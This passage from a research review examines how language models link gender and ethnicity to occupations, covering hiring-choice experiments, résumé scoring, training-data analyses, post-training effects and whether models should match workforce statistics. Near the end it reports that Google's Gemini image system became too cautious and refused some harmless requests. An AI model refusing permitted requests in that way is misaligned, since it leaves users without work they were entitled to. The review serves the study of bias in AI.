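| National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, 1997 group | 6.35 | 6.39 | 6.90 | 6.94 |

Scrambling gender raised perplexity about four times as much as scrambling ethnicity in the first survey, and at least twelve times as much in the other two. Gender also had by far the larger influence in the GPT-2 results. In the first survey, scrambling both raised perplexity by 1.19, less than the 1.31 sum of the separate increases, although Athey and colleagues attribute part of the increase to an interaction between gender and ethnicity.

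Ethnicity may look less important than it is for two reasons. First, a person's earlier jobs already carry some information about their ethnicity, so the label adds less (the same is true of gender). Second, if most people in a survey belong to one ethnic group, randomly replacing a person's ethnicity often leaves it unchanged, whereas randomly replacing gender changes it about half the time.

The table measures how much the model relies on each detail, not how accurate it is for each group. A model could rely heavily on gender and still predict women's and men's careers equally well, or ignore ethnicity and still do much worse for Black workers than for White workers.

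### GPT-2 and first names

A first name is a weaker signal than a biography or a stated group, because the model has to infer the person's gender and background. Kirk and colleagues tested names in their GPT-2 study with the prompt "[Name] works as a ...". They chose 20 popular women's names and 20 popular men's names from each of five world regions. They generated 1,000 completions per name, or 200,000 in total, which was about half of the study's completions.

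The table shows the five most common jobs, as percentages of each group's predictions.

| Origin of name | Women's names | Men's names |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | writer 10, consultant 8, journalist 5, lawyer 4, teacher 4 | writer 9, consultant 8, journalist 7, lawyer 5, translator 4 |
| Americas | writer 10, consultant 8, journalist 5, lawyer 4, teacher 4 | writer 10, consultant 10, journalist 6, lawyer 5, manager 4 |
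| Asia | writer 9, consultant 6, translator 5, journalist 5, teacher 4 | consultant 10, writer 9, journalist 6, lawyer 4, translator 4 |
| Europe | writer 10, consultant 7, journalist 5, nurse 5, teacher 4 | writer 11, consultant 10, journalist 6, lawyer 4, producer 4 |
| Oceania | writer 9, consultant 7, teacher 5, nurse 4, journalist 4 | writer 11, consultant 8, journalist 5, teacher 4, lawyer 4 |

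Waitress, maid and security guard no longer appear, and the lists are nearly the same for women and men and for every region. Predictions for women are also no longer more concentrated than those for men. The top five jobs make up 29% to 31% of predictions for women's names and 32% to 35% for men's. Further down the lists, gender still matters more than region. Nurse and receptionist are predicted more often for women, and mechanic more often for men.

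Kirk and colleagues conclude that names affect GPT-2 less than explicit descriptions do, which they find reassuring for uses such as automated CV screening. They also write that the jobs for names are closer to those for "the man" and "the woman", but their own lists contradict this. The women's names share only teacher and nurse with the top five jobs for "the woman", and the men's names share only manager with the top five for "the man".

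A more likely explanation is that the two prompts resemble different kinds of writing. "Maria works as a" could easily come from the note about the author at the end of an article, where writers, consultants and journalists are common. "The woman works as a" reads more like fiction or a description of a stranger. If so, the predictions for names seem less stereotyped partly because GPT-2 is imitating author biographies, and names might lead to more stereotyped predictions in other kinds of sentences.

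The regions are also a poor measure of ethnicity in the United States, because names popular in the Americas come from many countries and the study didn't separate names that are more common among Black, White or Hispanic Americans. Averaging over 20 names could also hide strong associations with particular names. GPT-4o-mini's predictions for Asian people changed almost completely when a name replaced the stated group. This gives the general finding some support, although the GPT-4o-mini study used a poor sample of names.

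### Choosing between applicants

Hiring tools compare people more often than they complete sentences about them. *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 by telling them to act as a hiring manager and pick one name from a list of candidates with similar education and experience. The study used 320 first names, 40 for each combination of gender and four racial or ethnic groups. At least 80% of the people with each name belonged to the group it represented.

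In the main test, every list contained one name from each of the eight groups, and the order varied. The models made 400 choices for each of 40 occupations, so random selection would have picked each group about 50 times per occupation. The table shows the number of occupations in which each group was chosen most often.

| Group | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| White women | 28 | 26 |
| White men | 10 | 5 |
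| Black women | 0 | 1 |
| Black men | 1 | 2 |
| Hispanic women | 0 | 1 |
| Hispanic men | 0 | 2 |
| Asian women | 0 | 1 |
| Asian men | 1 | 2 |

White women's names came first in 70% of the occupations for GPT-3.5 and 65% for Llama 3. White names also did best when all the candidates on a list were the same gender. Rapper was one of the few exceptions, with both models favouring Black names.

These counts show which group came first but not by how much. A group that led in 28 occupations could have received 20% of the choices in each, or 90%. Forcing a model to choose one applicant may also turn a slight preference into a consistent one, and Nghiem and colleagues advise against using models this way. They suggest that some differences could reflect how common the names are in the training text. A preference for familiar names would still disadvantage applicants with rarer ones.

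The pattern changed when the models recommended a salary for one candidate at a time. The researchers took 20 real biographies for each of 28 occupations, removed the signs of gender and inserted different names. Candidates with women's names were usually offered slightly less than those with men's names, by an average of 0.7% for GPT-3.5 and 1.2% for Llama 3 in the jobs with a significant gap. GPT-3.5 offered White women less than White men in 19 occupations and more in none. Both models offered Black men more than White men in 16 occupations. The group that the models hired most often was therefore not the group they offered the highest salaries.

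### A preference is not a prediction

Nghiem and colleagues compared the models' hiring choices with the 2023 Current Population Survey for the 30 occupations they could match. Women were the majority in 15 of these occupations in the survey, but GPT-3.5 chose mostly women's names in 23 and Llama 3 in 22.

| Real majority | GPT-3.5 chose mostly women | Llama 3 chose mostly women |
|---|---|---|
| Women (15 occupations) | 14 | 14 |
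| Men (15 occupations) | 9 | 8 |

The models favoured women in more than half of the male-majority jobs. Newer models also produced more women than expected when they invented workers for profiles and stories. But the models here were choosing between applicants, and picking a woman for a job doesn't imply that most people who do it are women.

Nghiem and colleagues measured the average gap between a racial group's share of a model's choices for a job and the group's share of workers in that job. They included only White, Black and Asian people, and adjusted the survey figures to leave out Hispanic members of each group. The average gap was 8.3 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 9.0 for Llama 3, and they describe the models' choices as an imperfect reflection of the US workforce.

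A low error is not a good result here, because every group had the same number of equally qualified candidates. In an invented job, for example, 75% of workers are White, 15% are Black and 10% are Asian, and every list has one applicant from each group.

| Model | White chosen (%) | Black chosen (%) | Asian chosen (%) | Average error against the workforce (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 27.8 |
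| Copies the workforce | 75 | 15 | 10 | 0 |

The model that treats the applicants equally has an error of almost 28 points, while the one with a perfect score picks the White applicant five times as often as the equally qualified Black one. The real lists also contained Hispanic names, so the numbers differ, but the same reasoning applies. The models could reach errors of 8 or 9 points only because they strongly preferred White names.

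Comparing a model's output with the workforce makes sense when the model's task is to describe who does a job. If it is choosing between applicants, the relevant comparison is with the applicant pool and the applicants' qualifications.

The Hispanic results are harder to interpret because Nghiem and colleagues used a correlation instead of an average error. The correlation was 0.43 for GPT-3.5 and 0.50 for Llama 3, so both models chose Hispanic names somewhat more often for jobs with more Hispanic workers. But a correlation, like Kendall's tau, can be high even if a model chooses Hispanic names far too rarely.

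### Scoring the same résumé under different names

Newer studies attach different names to complete résumés. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested several models this way, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The models favoured female candidates and disadvantaged Black men with identical qualifications, according to the researchers' summary in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*. A simulation of résumé screening described in Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* also found that Black men faced the most serious discrimination in some systems.

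These results match GPT-3.5 and Llama 3's hiring choices about women, but not the same models' salary offers, which were often higher for Black men than for White men.

In *Can AI Judge You?*, an audit from November 2026, Roy, Majumdar and Deb found much weaker effects in four recent open models. They had the models score résumés out of 100 for 14 jobs in India, using either surnames associated with Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which have special protection under India's constitution, or other surnames. Overall, scores did not differ significantly between the two groups of surnames. Some pairs of names did get very different scores for the same résumé, such as 55 and 78, but the gaps went in both directions, and a search through many pairs will turn up extreme cases by chance.

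Roy and colleagues also tested 400 first names associated with White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and South Asian people. Three of the models showed no significant differences between any of the groups. The fourth, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra, had 29 significant comparisons. It gave one orthopaedic surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. Roy and colleagues point out that the lack of significant results for the other three models doesn't prove that names have no effect on them.

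The same four models had strong gender associations when Roy and colleagues asked them to make up names for people in various occupations. At most 0.24% of the names for orthopaedic surgeons were female, compared with 91% to nearly 100% of those for obstetricians and gynaecologists. Surnames from the protected castes and tribes made up only 8% to 11% of the invented names on average, although these groups are about 29% of India's population. So a model can associate orthopaedic surgery almost entirely with men and still not give a surgeon's résumé a detectably lower score when it has a woman's name on it. The résumé and job description include qualifications the model can use, whereas a request for a name provides little besides the job's association with a gender.

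## Where do the patterns come from, and what changes them?

Models seem to learn much of the link between gender and jobs from their training text, and post-training then makes them more likely to present workers as women. The source of the ethnic patterns is less clear, partly because writers rarely mention that someone is White. Prompts and incentives can change a model's answers, but no published test appears to show that they make job predictions more accurate for particular ethnic groups.

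### Jobs in word embeddings

Word embeddings are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts. They capture some of the associations in a body of text before any post-training. In *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings*, Charlesworth, Ghate and colleagues (2024) used embeddings built from 840 billion words of web text to sort 143 occupations among White men, White women, Black men and Black women.

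Flexible Intersectional Stereotype Extraction (FISE) compares a job's list of numbers with the lists for words such as "White", "Black", "man" and "woman". Suppose "librarian" has a similarity of 0.30 with the words for White people, 0.26 with those for Black people, 0.29 with those for women and 0.22 with those for men. It is closer to the words for White people and for women, so FISE assigns it to White women.

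Charlesworth and colleagues then sorted the same jobs using 2022 workforce data. They classed a job as male if more than half of its workers were men, and as White if the White share exceeded the Black share by more than 50 percentage points. A job whose workers were 60% White and 25% Black would therefore count as Black.

| Group | Share of jobs, workforce data (%) | Share of jobs, text (%) |
|---|---|---|
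| White men | 48 | 59 |
| White women | 37 | 20 |
| Black men | 10 | 12 |
| Black women | 5 | 9 |

Text and workforce data agreed on 57% of the jobs, which Charlesworth and colleagues report as no better than chance. But their test statistic fits a chance rate of 50%, which would suit two categories, not four. Two unrelated lists with the shares in the table would agree on only about 37% of jobs:

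(0.48 × 0.59) + (0.37 × 0.20) + (0.10 × 0.12) + (0.05 × 0.09) = 0.37

The text contains some information about who does which job, but not much, because assigning every job to White men would be right 48% of the time.

Agreement rose to 69% among jobs with a clearly skewed workforce, which for gender meant under 30% or over 70% women. The published statistics fit 29 correct answers out of 42, and with so few answers the true rate could be anywhere from 53% to 82%.

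Outside these clear cases, the embedding often associated jobs with a fairly even gender split with men. For example, women held 55% to 59% of jobs as judges, accountants and bartenders, but FISE assigned all three occupations to White men. This helps explain why White women have 37% of the jobs in the workforce data but only 20% in the text.

A model probably learns least from text about groups without distinctive jobs. Only about seven of the 143 jobs count as Black women's work, even though the cut-off allows jobs with a White majority. If text links most jobs more strongly to gender than to race, a model trained on it should predict similar jobs for women of every ethnicity, as GPT-2 does. However, FISE leaves out Asian and Hispanic people. It also combines separate scores for race and gender, so it can't detect associations specific to the phrase "Black woman".

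### From training text to predictions

To connect a model's output to its training text, researchers need access to that text, which most companies keep private. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) used OLMo 7B, an earlier relative of OLMo 3, because its developer had published the training data. For each of 220 jobs, the researchers searched a sample of 100,000 documents and counted the male and female words in sentences that mentioned the job. Only 28 of the jobs appeared more often with female words than with male ones.

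They then collected more than 3 million responses to prompts such as "On a typical day, the [job] ..." and counted gendered words the same way. The untuned model's gender proportions were close to those in the text, with slightly fewer women. Changing the prompt or the sampling settings made little difference.

This is good evidence that a model learns the pairings of gender and jobs in its training text. Proving that these pairings cause its predictions would take a further experiment, such as altering the text and retraining the model. The study covers only gender, so it can't show whether ethnic patterns arise in the same way.

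In the text, male and female words were almost equally common around healthcare support and cleaning jobs. Since women were scarce in the text overall, even an equal split is a strong association with women. How this affects predictions depends on the direction of the prompt. Suppose women are 30% of all the people in a text but 50% of its healthcare workers. A model that starts from the job and copies the text will make half of the healthcare workers women. A model that starts from the person will give women the job more often than men, by a factor of:

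(0.5 ÷ 0.3) ÷ (0.5 ÷ 0.7) = 2.33

If half the prompts are about women and half about men, 70% of the predicted healthcare workers will be women. A shortage of women in the text therefore lowers their share much more in stories that start from a named job than in prompts that start from a person, as in the GPT-2 experiment.

### When writers leave out "White"

Counting words works less well for ethnicity, because writers often don't mention it. According to research cited in *Marked Personas* (2023), writers of US texts usually don't mention race when they refer to White people, but often label people who aren't White. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) similarly reports that Dutch and German writers captioning photographs generally mentioned that someone was White only to contrast them with another person in the picture.

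A model's training text therefore describes many White workers without using the word "White" near their jobs. The model learns the word largely from passages that are about race or that contrast people. This could contribute to GPT-2's large errors for White workers, though neither study tests the effect on predicted jobs.

In the regressions by Kirk and colleagues, adding "White" to a prompt significantly changed GPT-2's predictions for men in about half of the jobs. This suggests that the model doesn't simply treat men without a stated race as White.

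### Before and after post-training

GPT-2 and newer models differ most visibly in how many women they write about. Chen and colleagues found that ten newer models made most characters women, while GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, made 82% of the main characters men when given the same story prompt. The researchers suggest that post-training explains the reversal, since GPT-4o had a great deal of it and GPT-2 XL had none.

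But this comparison can't isolate the cause of the difference between the two models. GPT-4o also differs from GPT-2 XL in size, training text and age, and any of these could affect the result. The prompt could too, because it asks for a story, and a model that hasn't been tuned to follow requests may produce a different kind of text.

Gadhia and colleagues used a better design, testing OLMo 3 before post-training and after each of its three stages. The table shows how much the odds that a character was a woman had risen by the end of each stage, compared with the untuned model. The last two columns convert these odds into shares of women for two imaginary jobs.

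| Latest stage of training | Odds of a woman, relative to the untuned model | Share of women if it was 10% before (%) | Share of women if it was 50% before (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 2.31 | 20 | 70 |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | 2.77 | 24 | 73 |
| Tasks with automatically checked answers | 3.14 | 26 | 76 |

The same increase in odds can turn a balanced job into a mostly female one while leaving a male-dominated job mostly male.

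The first row is hard to interpret because the prompt changed along with the model. The untuned version continued a first-person description, while the tuned versions received an instruction. All three tuned versions had the same prompt, and the odds rose by a factor of only 1.36 (3.14 ÷ 2.31) from the first to the last. Post-training probably increases the share of women, but this study may overstate the increase.

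Simple word counts in the tuning data don't explain the extra women. Gadhia and colleagues examined the 2.1 million examples used in the first stage of tuning and found only 7.7% more female words than male ones. Most of the 15 jobs in the study appeared in those examples mainly with men, yet the tuned model assigned more women to those jobs.

Post-training can't be the whole explanation either. The untuned OLMo 3 already overrepresented women in most jobs, whereas the untuned OLMo 7B underrepresented them. The two studies used different prompts and ways of identifying gender, but the contrast suggests that changes in the original training text also matter.

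In OLMo 7B, too, the tuned versions gave women a larger share, but the stereotyped differences between jobs remained. Thaler and colleagues also had to change the prompts, using unfinished sentences for the untuned model and questions for the tuned ones.

When the prompt stated a person's gender, post-training affected stories about women and men differently. OLMo 3's stories about men became much more varied in content at every stage, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. Its stories about women became only 0.27 standard deviations more varied after the first stage, and after the other two they were not significantly more varied than the untuned model's. Van der Linden and colleagues tested only finished models, so it is unclear whether post-training also causes models to give nearly everyone in a job the same gender.

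### Race and gender in hiring decisions

The best comparison of tuned and untuned models that includes race is a study of hiring. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) gave 29 models the profiles of invented candidates for 177 occupations. Each profile stated the candidate's race, gender, any disability and measured qualifications. Ten of the tuned models had an untuned counterpart.

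In these ten pairs, post-training increased women's advantage over otherwise identical men from about 3% to 13%, and Black candidates' advantage over otherwise identical White candidates from about 2% to 10%. These figures are differences in how often the models selected each group, calculated from the published effects.

Wang and colleagues describe the changes as increases of 396% and 413%, which sound larger because the starting values were so small. The weight on qualifications also grew, by 235% to 352%, since the untuned models barely responded to anything in the profiles, so much of the change may come from the models learning to do the task at all. Gender and race still gained more weight than any of the qualifications.

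The effects of race and gender were additive, with no significant interaction. In the tuned models overall, the two advantages together imply that a Black woman was about 22% more likely to be chosen than an otherwise identical White man.

By contrast, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 mostly chose White women's names. Wang and colleagues stated race explicitly instead of implying it with a name, which may make a tuned model more likely to respond to norms about discrimination. Both results concern hiring preferences, not predictions of who does a job.

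Wang and colleagues also looked for a cause in the tuning data. They examined 110,295 examples from the safety part of the data for OLMo 3 and counted those about how people perceive or treat each group. Disability appeared least often in these examples and was the only one of the three characteristics that the tuned models penalised on average. But race appeared more often than gender, even though women gained a larger advantage than Black candidates, so the counts only partly explain the results.

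### Internal estimates of expertise

A model may represent people differently in ways its answers don't show. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), Fuentes and Mueller looked for such differences in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, three small open models from Google and Meta.

As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. Fuentes and Mueller wrote sentences typical of an expert, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and others typical of a novice. They averaged the activations for each set and subtracted the novice average from the expert one. The result, **e**, is a direction in the model's activations that should correspond to expertise. The score for a new prompt is:

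expertise score = **h** · **e** ÷ ‖**e**‖

Here **h** is the list of activations at the end of the prompt, and ‖**e**‖ is the length of **e**. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. For example, if each list had only two numbers, **e** = (3, 4) would have length 5, and **h** = (2, 1) would score (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) ÷ 5 = 2. A higher score means the activations point further in the expert direction.

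Fuentes and Mueller tested whether this direction affects what a model does by adding a multiple of **e** to the activations, a technique called steering. Steering toward expertise made answers to work questions harder to read, and steering away made them simpler. They also had the models decide whether to hire applicants for an IT job. The table shows the percentage hired.

| Model | Steered away from expertise | No steering | Steered toward expertise |
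|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8 | 49.6 | 74.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2 | 95.3 | 98.9 |

Steering therefore works, at least downward. Llama's result is puzzling because the applicants it rejected without steering had slightly higher expertise scores than those it hired. Strong steering along a direction can change a decision even if natural variation along that direction has little effect.

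In their main test, Fuentes and Mueller used 100 questions for each of 20 professions and added a sentence about the user, such as "For reference, I'm a woman, and I'm a developer." The user's race and gender changed the expertise score but hardly affected the reading level of the answers. The groups with higher scores differed by model. Gemma-2-2B gave higher scores to White and Black users than to Hispanic and Asian users, while Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to Black and Hispanic users.

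The differences were larger for combinations of race and gender. In Gemma-2-9B, Black women and Hispanic women scored higher than the other groups, and White men scored considerably lower. Stating a relevant occupation narrowed the gaps but did not remove them. Fuentes and Mueller did not compare these scores with the sum of the separate effects, so the scores may not reflect an interaction between race and gender. Instruction tuning mostly left the order of the groups unchanged, which suggests that tuning changes how a model answers more than how it represents people.

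The hiring results don't establish that the model has a hidden bias while treating groups equally. The paper's main text reports that the internal scores differed between groups in this task, but its appendix reports no significant differences. The test could also have missed unequal hiring. Gemma-2-9B hired 80% of applicants with White men's names and 77% of those with White women's, a difference of four résumés out of 111. If the groups were independent samples, a gap would need to be about 11 points to be significant, though a paired comparison of the same résumés would be more sensitive.

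### Debiasing with examples

Changing the prompt is the easiest way to change a model's predictions. Gorti, Chadha and Gaur (2024), in *Unboxing Occupational Bias*, gave models stereotyped sentences to avoid, such as "The Indian man works as a software engineer", followed by alternatives such as "The black woman works as a software engineer". They chose the examples by comparing earlier answers with US labour data. With 32 examples in the prompt, their bias score fell from 1.28 to 0.05 for Llama 3.1 and from 0.87 to 0.40 for GPT-4o.

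These scores don't show that the predictions became more accurate. The test asked for the best job for someone such as "a white jewish woman", with "cannot determine" as the correct answer. The score was:

bias score = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × biased answers ÷ "cannot determine" answers − 1)

A model that always declines to name a job has an accuracy of 1 and a bias score of 0, which is how Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect result when given no examples. If a model always names a job, and its answers exactly match the proportions of the real workforce, the formula divides by zero and gives no score. Gorti and colleagues also interpret the numbers inconsistently, describing Mixtral's starting score of 0.68 first as resistance to stereotypes and later as a sign of stereotyping.

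The examples contain no workforce percentages either, so they steer a model away from stereotypes but not towards the labour data. After seeing them, Mixtral repeatedly chose "doctor". Giving everyone the same job removes differences between groups but misrepresents the workforce. Gorti and colleagues report no separate results for ethnic groups or combinations of gender and ethnicity, so we don't know whether the method helped some groups more than others.

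### Stereotypes that form during a task

Models can also develop job stereotypes about groups that don't appear in their training text. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, a 2025 study from Princeton and the University of Chicago, Wu, Liu and colleagues had models play a hiring game designed for people. The player fills 40 vacancies in a fictional city, for jobs such as lawyer, doctor, childcare aide or janitor. For each vacancy, the player chooses among four applicants, one from each of four invented groups (the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki). The player then learns whether the hire succeeded and earns a point if it did.

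Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the player doesn't know this. If a Tufa succeeds as a doctor, a player may keep hiring Tufas as doctors and never learn that the other groups are just as good.

Wu and colleagues divided the jobs into four classes, according to how competent and how warm people consider the workers, and measured how unevenly each group was spread across them:

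stratification index = 2 − average of H(group)

H is the entropy of a group's hires across the four classes, measured in bits. The index is 0 if every group's hires are spread evenly over all four classes, 1 if they are split evenly between two classes, and 2 if they are all in one.

| Player | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning before each choice | 0.89 |
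| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Random choice scores above zero because 40 hires are too few to come out perfectly even. The strongest models in the study averaged 1.39, well above people's scores. Newer and larger models separated the groups more than their predecessors. Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku when both answered directly.

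For most models, the groups ended up in different jobs each time the game restarted, about as unpredictably as with human players. This suggests that the stereotypes came from early successes rather than from the sound of the names. But when Claude Sonnet 4 answered directly, its assignments were much more similar from game to game. The prompt always listed the groups in the same order, so a preference for certain names or positions in the list may explain part of its high index.

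Any strategy in this game earns an average of 36 points out of 40, so the models didn't lower their expected score by separating the groups. When Wu and colleagues lowered the chance of success to 10%, there was less reason to stick with one group, and the index generally fell. With more realistic chances, ranging from 6% to 87% depending on the job, GPT-4o still had an index of 0.82 when it answered directly.

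This can't explain GPT-2's predictions, because the model generated each completion independently and received no feedback. But it is relevant to systems that make a series of decisions and remember the results. Such a system could start without any stereotype about a group and still end up steering its members into one kind of job.

Wu and colleagues found that raising the temperature to 1.5 significantly reduced separation in only one of four models. Asking the models for fair decisions or describing the city as one that values diversity had limited effects. Giving the models relevant facts about each person helped more. In a similar game about where to settle refugees, adding age and education lowered the index by an average of 0.70, compared with 0.42 for hair colour and tattoo shape.

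A bonus for variety worked best. On top of the point for a successful hire, the player earned:

bonus = 1 ÷ (1 + previous hires from that group in that class of jobs)

The first Tufa hired in a class of jobs earns a bonus of 1, the second earns 1/2 and the third 1/3, so choosing a group with fewer hires earns a larger bonus. This brought nearly every model except Gemini below the index for random choice. The bonus is harmless in the game because all the applicants are equally able. Wu and colleagues note that if success rates did differ between groups, for example because of unequal education, enforcing variety could reduce the number of successful hires.

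## Should a model match the workforce or correct for its inequalities?

Whether a model should match the workforce depends on the request. It should give the real figures when asked who does a job, but it shouldn't use them to choose between applicants. The question is harder for fiction and other writing about invented people, because facts don't determine which mix of people the model should produce.

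Kirk and colleagues are sure that a model should not exaggerate existing occupational segregation, but find it "less clear" whether a model should reflect the real distribution of workers or correct for it.

### Three positions

Two of the main positions appear in earlier work on image search. *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) compared women's share of Google's image results for 45 jobs with their share of US workers in those jobs. The results slightly exaggerated the gender split and slightly under-represented women overall. For a job with equal numbers of women and men, about 45% of the pictures would show women.

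Kay and colleagues then described three ways to design such a search engine. A "reality model" matches the workforce, a "balanced model" shows women and men equally or closer to equally, and a "stereotype model" exaggerates the real differences or leaves an existing exaggeration in place. They did not recommend any of the three. A company that only followed user ratings could end up with the stereotype model, which few people would defend on principle, because participants rated results more highly when the pictures matched the job's usual gender.

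The third main position is that the right standard depends on the task. *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins* (2025), for example, tests models separately on factual questions, where the answers should follow real statistics, and on everyday scenarios, where they should be fair.

Someone who wants a model to match the workforce would count any difference between the two as an error, so GPT-2's pull towards parity would be as much an error as an exaggeration of the same size. Someone who wants equal shares would object even to a perfect match if the job itself is segregated. On the task-based view, the error is applying the wrong standard for the task, such as evening out the shares when reporting a statistic or using a statistic to rank an applicant.

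### The case of housekeepers

These positions can differ widely for a job like housekeeping, where Hispanic women made up an estimated 44% of workers in 2019. The table applies each position literally to three requests.

| Request | Match the workforce | Show groups equally | Let the task decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| What share of housekeepers are Hispanic women? | 38% to 49%, probably about 44% | 12.5%, which is false | The real figure |
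| Write 100 separate stories about a housekeeper | About 44 Hispanic women | 12 or 13 Hispanic women | Depends on the purpose of the stories |
| Choose a shortlist of applicants | About 44% of places for Hispanic women | 12.5% of places | No fixed share; judge each applicant |

The 12.5% comes from dividing housekeepers equally among eight groups, one for each combination of two genders and four ethnicities. Kay and colleagues proposed the balanced model for pictures, not for factual questions. The first row applies it to a factual question to test how far the idea extends, and doesn't represent a view that anyone holds.

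For stories, a model's worst prediction by one standard can be nearly right by another. Hispanic women were about 10% of GPT-2's predicted maids and cleaners, or 15% before rescaling. That is far too low if the model should match the workforce, but close to right if it should give each group an equal share. Gemini's figure of nearly 90% is much too high by either standard, so people who disagree about which to use could still agree that Gemini should make fewer of its housekeepers Hispanic women.

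The same is true of chief executives. *Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) asked six recent models to create a US chief executive 30 times each. Between 77% and 100% of the characters were women, depending on the model. Women are 33.0% of real chief executives and 49.8% of US residents, so the models overshot both figures and an equal split.

### Harm in portrayal and harm in opportunity

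Kirk and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm, which can occur independently. Representational harm comes from how a group is portrayed, for example if nearly every housekeeper in a model's stories is a Hispanic woman. Allocational harm comes from who gets jobs or other opportunities, for example if a hiring tool steers a Hispanic accountant towards cleaning work.

Kirk and colleagues expect GPT-2's weaker associations between names and occupations to reduce allocational harm, but its strong associations with explicit descriptions still cause representational harm to whole groups.

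The two harms can be connected. Kay and colleagues cite research suggesting that stereotypes about a job can affect who considers it as a career. But the two harms need different remedies, because changing the mix of characters in stories does not make a hiring tool fair.

For example, suppose 100 equally qualified people apply for a housekeeping job, 60 of them Hispanic women, and the shortlist has eight places. If group membership plays no part, everyone has an 8% chance. If each of the eight groups gets one place, a Hispanic woman's chance falls to 1.7% (1 in 60), while the average for everyone else rises to 17.5% (7 in 40). Reserving 44% of the places for Hispanic women, to match the workforce, also gives them a lower chance than the others, about 6% compared with 11%.

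Group statistics are a poor basis for judging job applicants, because an application supplies more specific information and a group's typical jobs are a poor guide to an individual anyway. Kay and colleagues accept that accurate stereotypes "may be useful" when more specific information is missing.

US law also limits what a hiring tool may do. According to *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025), federal law generally prohibits discrimination by characteristics such as race and sex. The law allows exceptions, including some measures to remedy past discrimination, but a group's share of the current workforce does not generally justify preferring or rejecting its members.

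### Does matching make inequality look natural?

Van der Linden and colleagues warn that matching the workforce can "naturalize inequities", or make them seem normal and inevitable. Zheng and colleagues go further, arguing that even accurate workforce data doesn't show that invented characters should match the workforce.

Some evidence suggests that portrayals affect beliefs. Kay and colleagues asked people to estimate the percentage of women in various jobs. Two weeks later, they showed the same people sets of up to eight pictures with an altered gender balance, then immediately asked again. Replacing an all-male set with an all-female one would raise the estimate by about 7 percentage points on average. The experiment doesn't show whether the change lasted, or whether stories have the same effect as pictures.

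This result also supports the opposite view, because if pictures change what people believe, balanced ones could make a segregated job look more equal than it is. Van der Linden and colleagues also note that such "surface fairness" can hide deeper disparities. Someone who thinks housekeeping is evenly divided among groups has less reason to ask why so many Hispanic women do it.

Matching the workforce would also be a large correction for many newer models. For example, it would cut the share of Hispanic women among Gemini's housekeepers by about half. The worry that matching makes inequality look natural is therefore a stronger objection to matching as a final goal than to matching as an improvement on these models' current output.

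### Does balancing misinform?

Zheng and colleagues point out that an invented character has no true identity, so no single story can be wrong about it. That is a good argument when readers know the story is fiction, but a weaker one when people use invented characters as evidence. Designers already use model-written profiles to represent customers, and an equal mix of invented housekeepers would mislead a company that treated it as a sample of real ones.

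Equal shares also depend on the choice of categories. With four ethnic groups and two genders, Hispanic women are one of eight groups and get 12.5%. Splitting "Hispanic" into "Mexican" and "other Hispanic" creates ten groups with 10% each. Hispanic women make up two of these, so their total share rises to 20% even though the population hasn't changed. Equal shares for groups also give each member of a small group more weight than each member of a large one.

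Zheng and colleagues would rather give each person equal weight than each group. For a story set in the United States with no other stated purpose, they would use each group's share of residents. About a fifth of US residents are Hispanic, so Hispanic women would be roughly 10% of the characters, among housekeepers and chief executives alike. They would use workforce shares only if someone had a reason to reproduce the workforce, such as simulating it or reconstructing a historical period.

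This proposal avoids the problem with categories, but it depends on the premise that naming a country makes all its residents the relevant population. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that others could reject this premise, and that distance from their target doesn't by itself prove unfairness.

They also measured how much the choice of target matters. They collected 51,840 descriptions of people from six models, covering 12 places and six roles, and compared the ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation of the people described with each place's population. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the average gap was between 0.51 and 0.61 when the prompts required the models to state these characteristics. Using equal shares for each group as the target instead of the local population changed individual gaps by an average of 0.28 to 0.36, increasing some and decreasing others. For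 every model, the average change was more than half the average original gap, so an audit's result can depend heavily on a choice that many auditors never justify.

### Google's Gemini images

A correction can cause errors when it is applied regardless of the task. In February 2024, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people after it produced racially diverse Nazis and other historical errors. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned the system to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The system had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

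Raghavan still treated diversity as a goal. He wrote that someone who asks for a picture of football players may well want a range of people, but that someone who asks for a specific kind of person or a historical setting should get an accurate picture. This is a version of the task-based position. The episode is a better argument against applying one correction to every request than against correction in general.

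### Can models tell when group differences matter?

The task-based position works only if a model, or the person using it, can recognise which standard applies. Wang, Phan and colleagues call part of this ability "difference awareness". They reviewed 37 earlier fairness tests for language models and found that 32 reward a model for ignoring differences between groups.

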